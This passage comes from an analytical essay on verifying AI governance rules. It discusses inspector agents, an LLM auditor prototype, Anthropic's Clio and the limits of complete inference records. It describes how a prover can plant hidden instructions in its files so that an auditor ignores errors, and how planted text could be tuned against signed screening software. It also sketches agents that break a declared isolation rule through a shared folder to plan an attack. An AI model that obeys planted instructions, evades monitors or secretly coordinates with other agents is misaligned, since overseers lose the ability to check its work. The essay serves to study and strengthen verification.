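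The alternative is to read everything. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a model can read text three to five times as fast as it can generate it. Screening every answer with an equally large model would therefore take as much capacity as 2,000 to 3,300 of the operator's accelerators. A smaller model would need less, but would presumably make more mistakes.

Cankaya proposes inspector agents, AI programs that would read sampled records inside the isolated checking room and look for banned uses. They would disclose almost nothing, because only the agreed verdict would leave the room. Nobody has measured their error rate, since they are still a proposal.

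The nearest working example is the prototype in *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), which checks private files. The verifier sends questions to an auditor, a language model meant to run in a trusted execution environment. The auditor can list, search and read the prover's files, but may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer therefore carries at most two bits, and a session of 40 questions discloses at most 80. This limit applies to each session separately, so a verifier that found a way to use all 80 bits could obtain a 256-bit secret key in four sessions.

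Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science papers with published code. He asked it whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. When he supplied the wrong paper for each codebase, the system correctly answered no to both questions every time. With the right papers, most answers were yes, and the few unexpected ones seemed correct on inspection.

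Three further questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete. The code was the same in both tests, but 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed. Rowstron attributes this to borderline cases. A treaty would probably depend on borderline judgements more often than on ones as clear as spotting a mismatched paper.

He emulated the protected hardware, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini model over the internet. Each codebase took 20 to 85 minutes. He did not check every answer by hand.

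The main weakness is that the prover supplies the files. It can hide instructions in them that tell the auditor to ignore errors, and Rowstron accepts that he can't prevent this without making the audit worse. He relies on the prover having committed to every file beforehand, so the planted text remains as evidence. But the detailed record stays with the prover or is encrypted with its key. A court could order a company to hand over the record, but a rival state could refuse.

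Inspector agents would face the same attack. Under Cankaya's design, both sides sign the screening software before it runs, so the prover could test planted text on its own copy until something worked. Rescreening old records with newer software would help, because the prover couldn't have tested the planted text on it beforehand.

Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, summarises use across a whole service. The company's Claude model summarises each conversation without personal details, groups similar summaries and titles each group. Clio then drops any group with too few users. Analysts see topics and their approximate shares, such as how many people ask for help with web development. On roughly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

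That may be enough to show that a service is used mainly for programming, but not that nobody uses it for a banned purpose, because the privacy threshold removes the small groups a verifier would be looking for. A user can also describe a harmful project as something innocent, and an accurate summary will repeat the false description. Anthropic runs Clio on its own service, so an outside verifier would first have to establish that Clio had received all the conversations.

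### Whether a complete record is enough

Cankaya argues that totals, such as the computation used to train a model, reveal too little about compliance. He wants evidence that uniquely identifies every forward pass, because with it "you can —in principle— screen for any governance objective". He presents this as an assertion for others to criticise. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The record includes every computation.
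2. Each entry correctly identifies the model, the input and the output.
3. These facts determine whether the operator has broken the rule.
4. A person or program can work that out from the record, quickly and accurately enough to be useful.
5. Both sides agree on what the rule means.

Completeness checks and re-execution are meant to establish the first two premises. Even if they succeed, the use ban causes trouble for the others.

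Suppose a customer asks a model for 500 short comments praising a new law. A political party could give them to volunteers who post under their own names, or somebody could post them from 500 fake accounts. The model, prompts and answers are identical in both cases, but only the second use breaks a ban on covert influence campaigns. The third premise is false here because whether the ban was broken depends on what happened after the text left the data centre, which no inspector could recover from the record.

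The drafter could instead write a rule about something the operator records. One of Cankaya's examples is a ban on helping unapproved users in high-risk fields such as biology. An operator that verifies its customers' identities could log whether each user was approved. The verifier would still need a workable definition of the field, and some assurance that approved users weren't passing answers to unapproved ones.

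Dividing a task among several operators can also hide its purpose. A fraudster could have one service write a letter that appears to come from a bank, another translate it, and a third build a web page with a login form. Even if all three operators kept perfect records, none of those records would show a fraud. Computation divided between two companies can be measured by adding their totals, but harm cannot be measured this way, because each request is harmless on its own.

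An inspector with access to all three records might notice that one service translated a letter another had written. Comparing hashes would find an exact copy, but not a copy with one word changed. A more thorough search would require rival companies, or rival states, to let one program read all their customers' conversations.

The fifth premise fails when the parties disagree about what the rule means. One state may regard its broadcaster's posts abroad as public diplomacy, while another regards them as covert influence. Complete records would show who wrote each post but would not resolve this disagreement. In Cankaya's checking room, each side's computers would apply that side's reading, and the disagreement would block any verdict.

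The two sides could reduce this risk by judging a few thousand example conversations before they sign and limiting the ban to the kinds of cases they agree on. The rule would be narrower than either side wanted, but inspectors could measure their errors against the examples.

### Testing a declared isolation rule

Some rules about behaviour are much easier to state than the use ban. Suppose the operator tests 1,000 AI agents at once and declares that they are isolated from one another, but they can all write to the same storage folder. Some use it to exchange messages and plan an attack on another company's website.

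The isolation rule is the formula G ¬message(a, b) for any two agents a and b. This is a safety property, and a monitor that received the right events would report a breach at the first message.

Many of the checks designed for data centres would probably find nothing wrong. The agents are running inference, as declared, so attestation and power readings could match the declaration. Exact reruns would reproduce the agents' messages, because the agents did write them. Counting the computation used wouldn't reveal a problem either.

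A network tap at the edge of the data centre could capture the traffic to the other company's website. It would capture the messages between agents only if they also crossed that edge. If the tap recorded only hashes, someone would have to request the underlying data to recognise an attack.

The breach would be visible in records of every place where one agent can write and another can read. A verifier could also compare the agents' logs for text that one wrote and another received. A single agent's log might not be enough, since a file from another agent can look like any other file.

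Unlike traffic volumes and power readings, the agents' text might also help an investigator work out why they planned the attack.

The operator may sincerely declare that its agents are isolated and still be wrong. Checking the declaration requires testing the isolation itself, for example by having two agents try to exchange a harmless message and seeing whether the monitor reports it. Such a test covers only the channels the tester has thought of.
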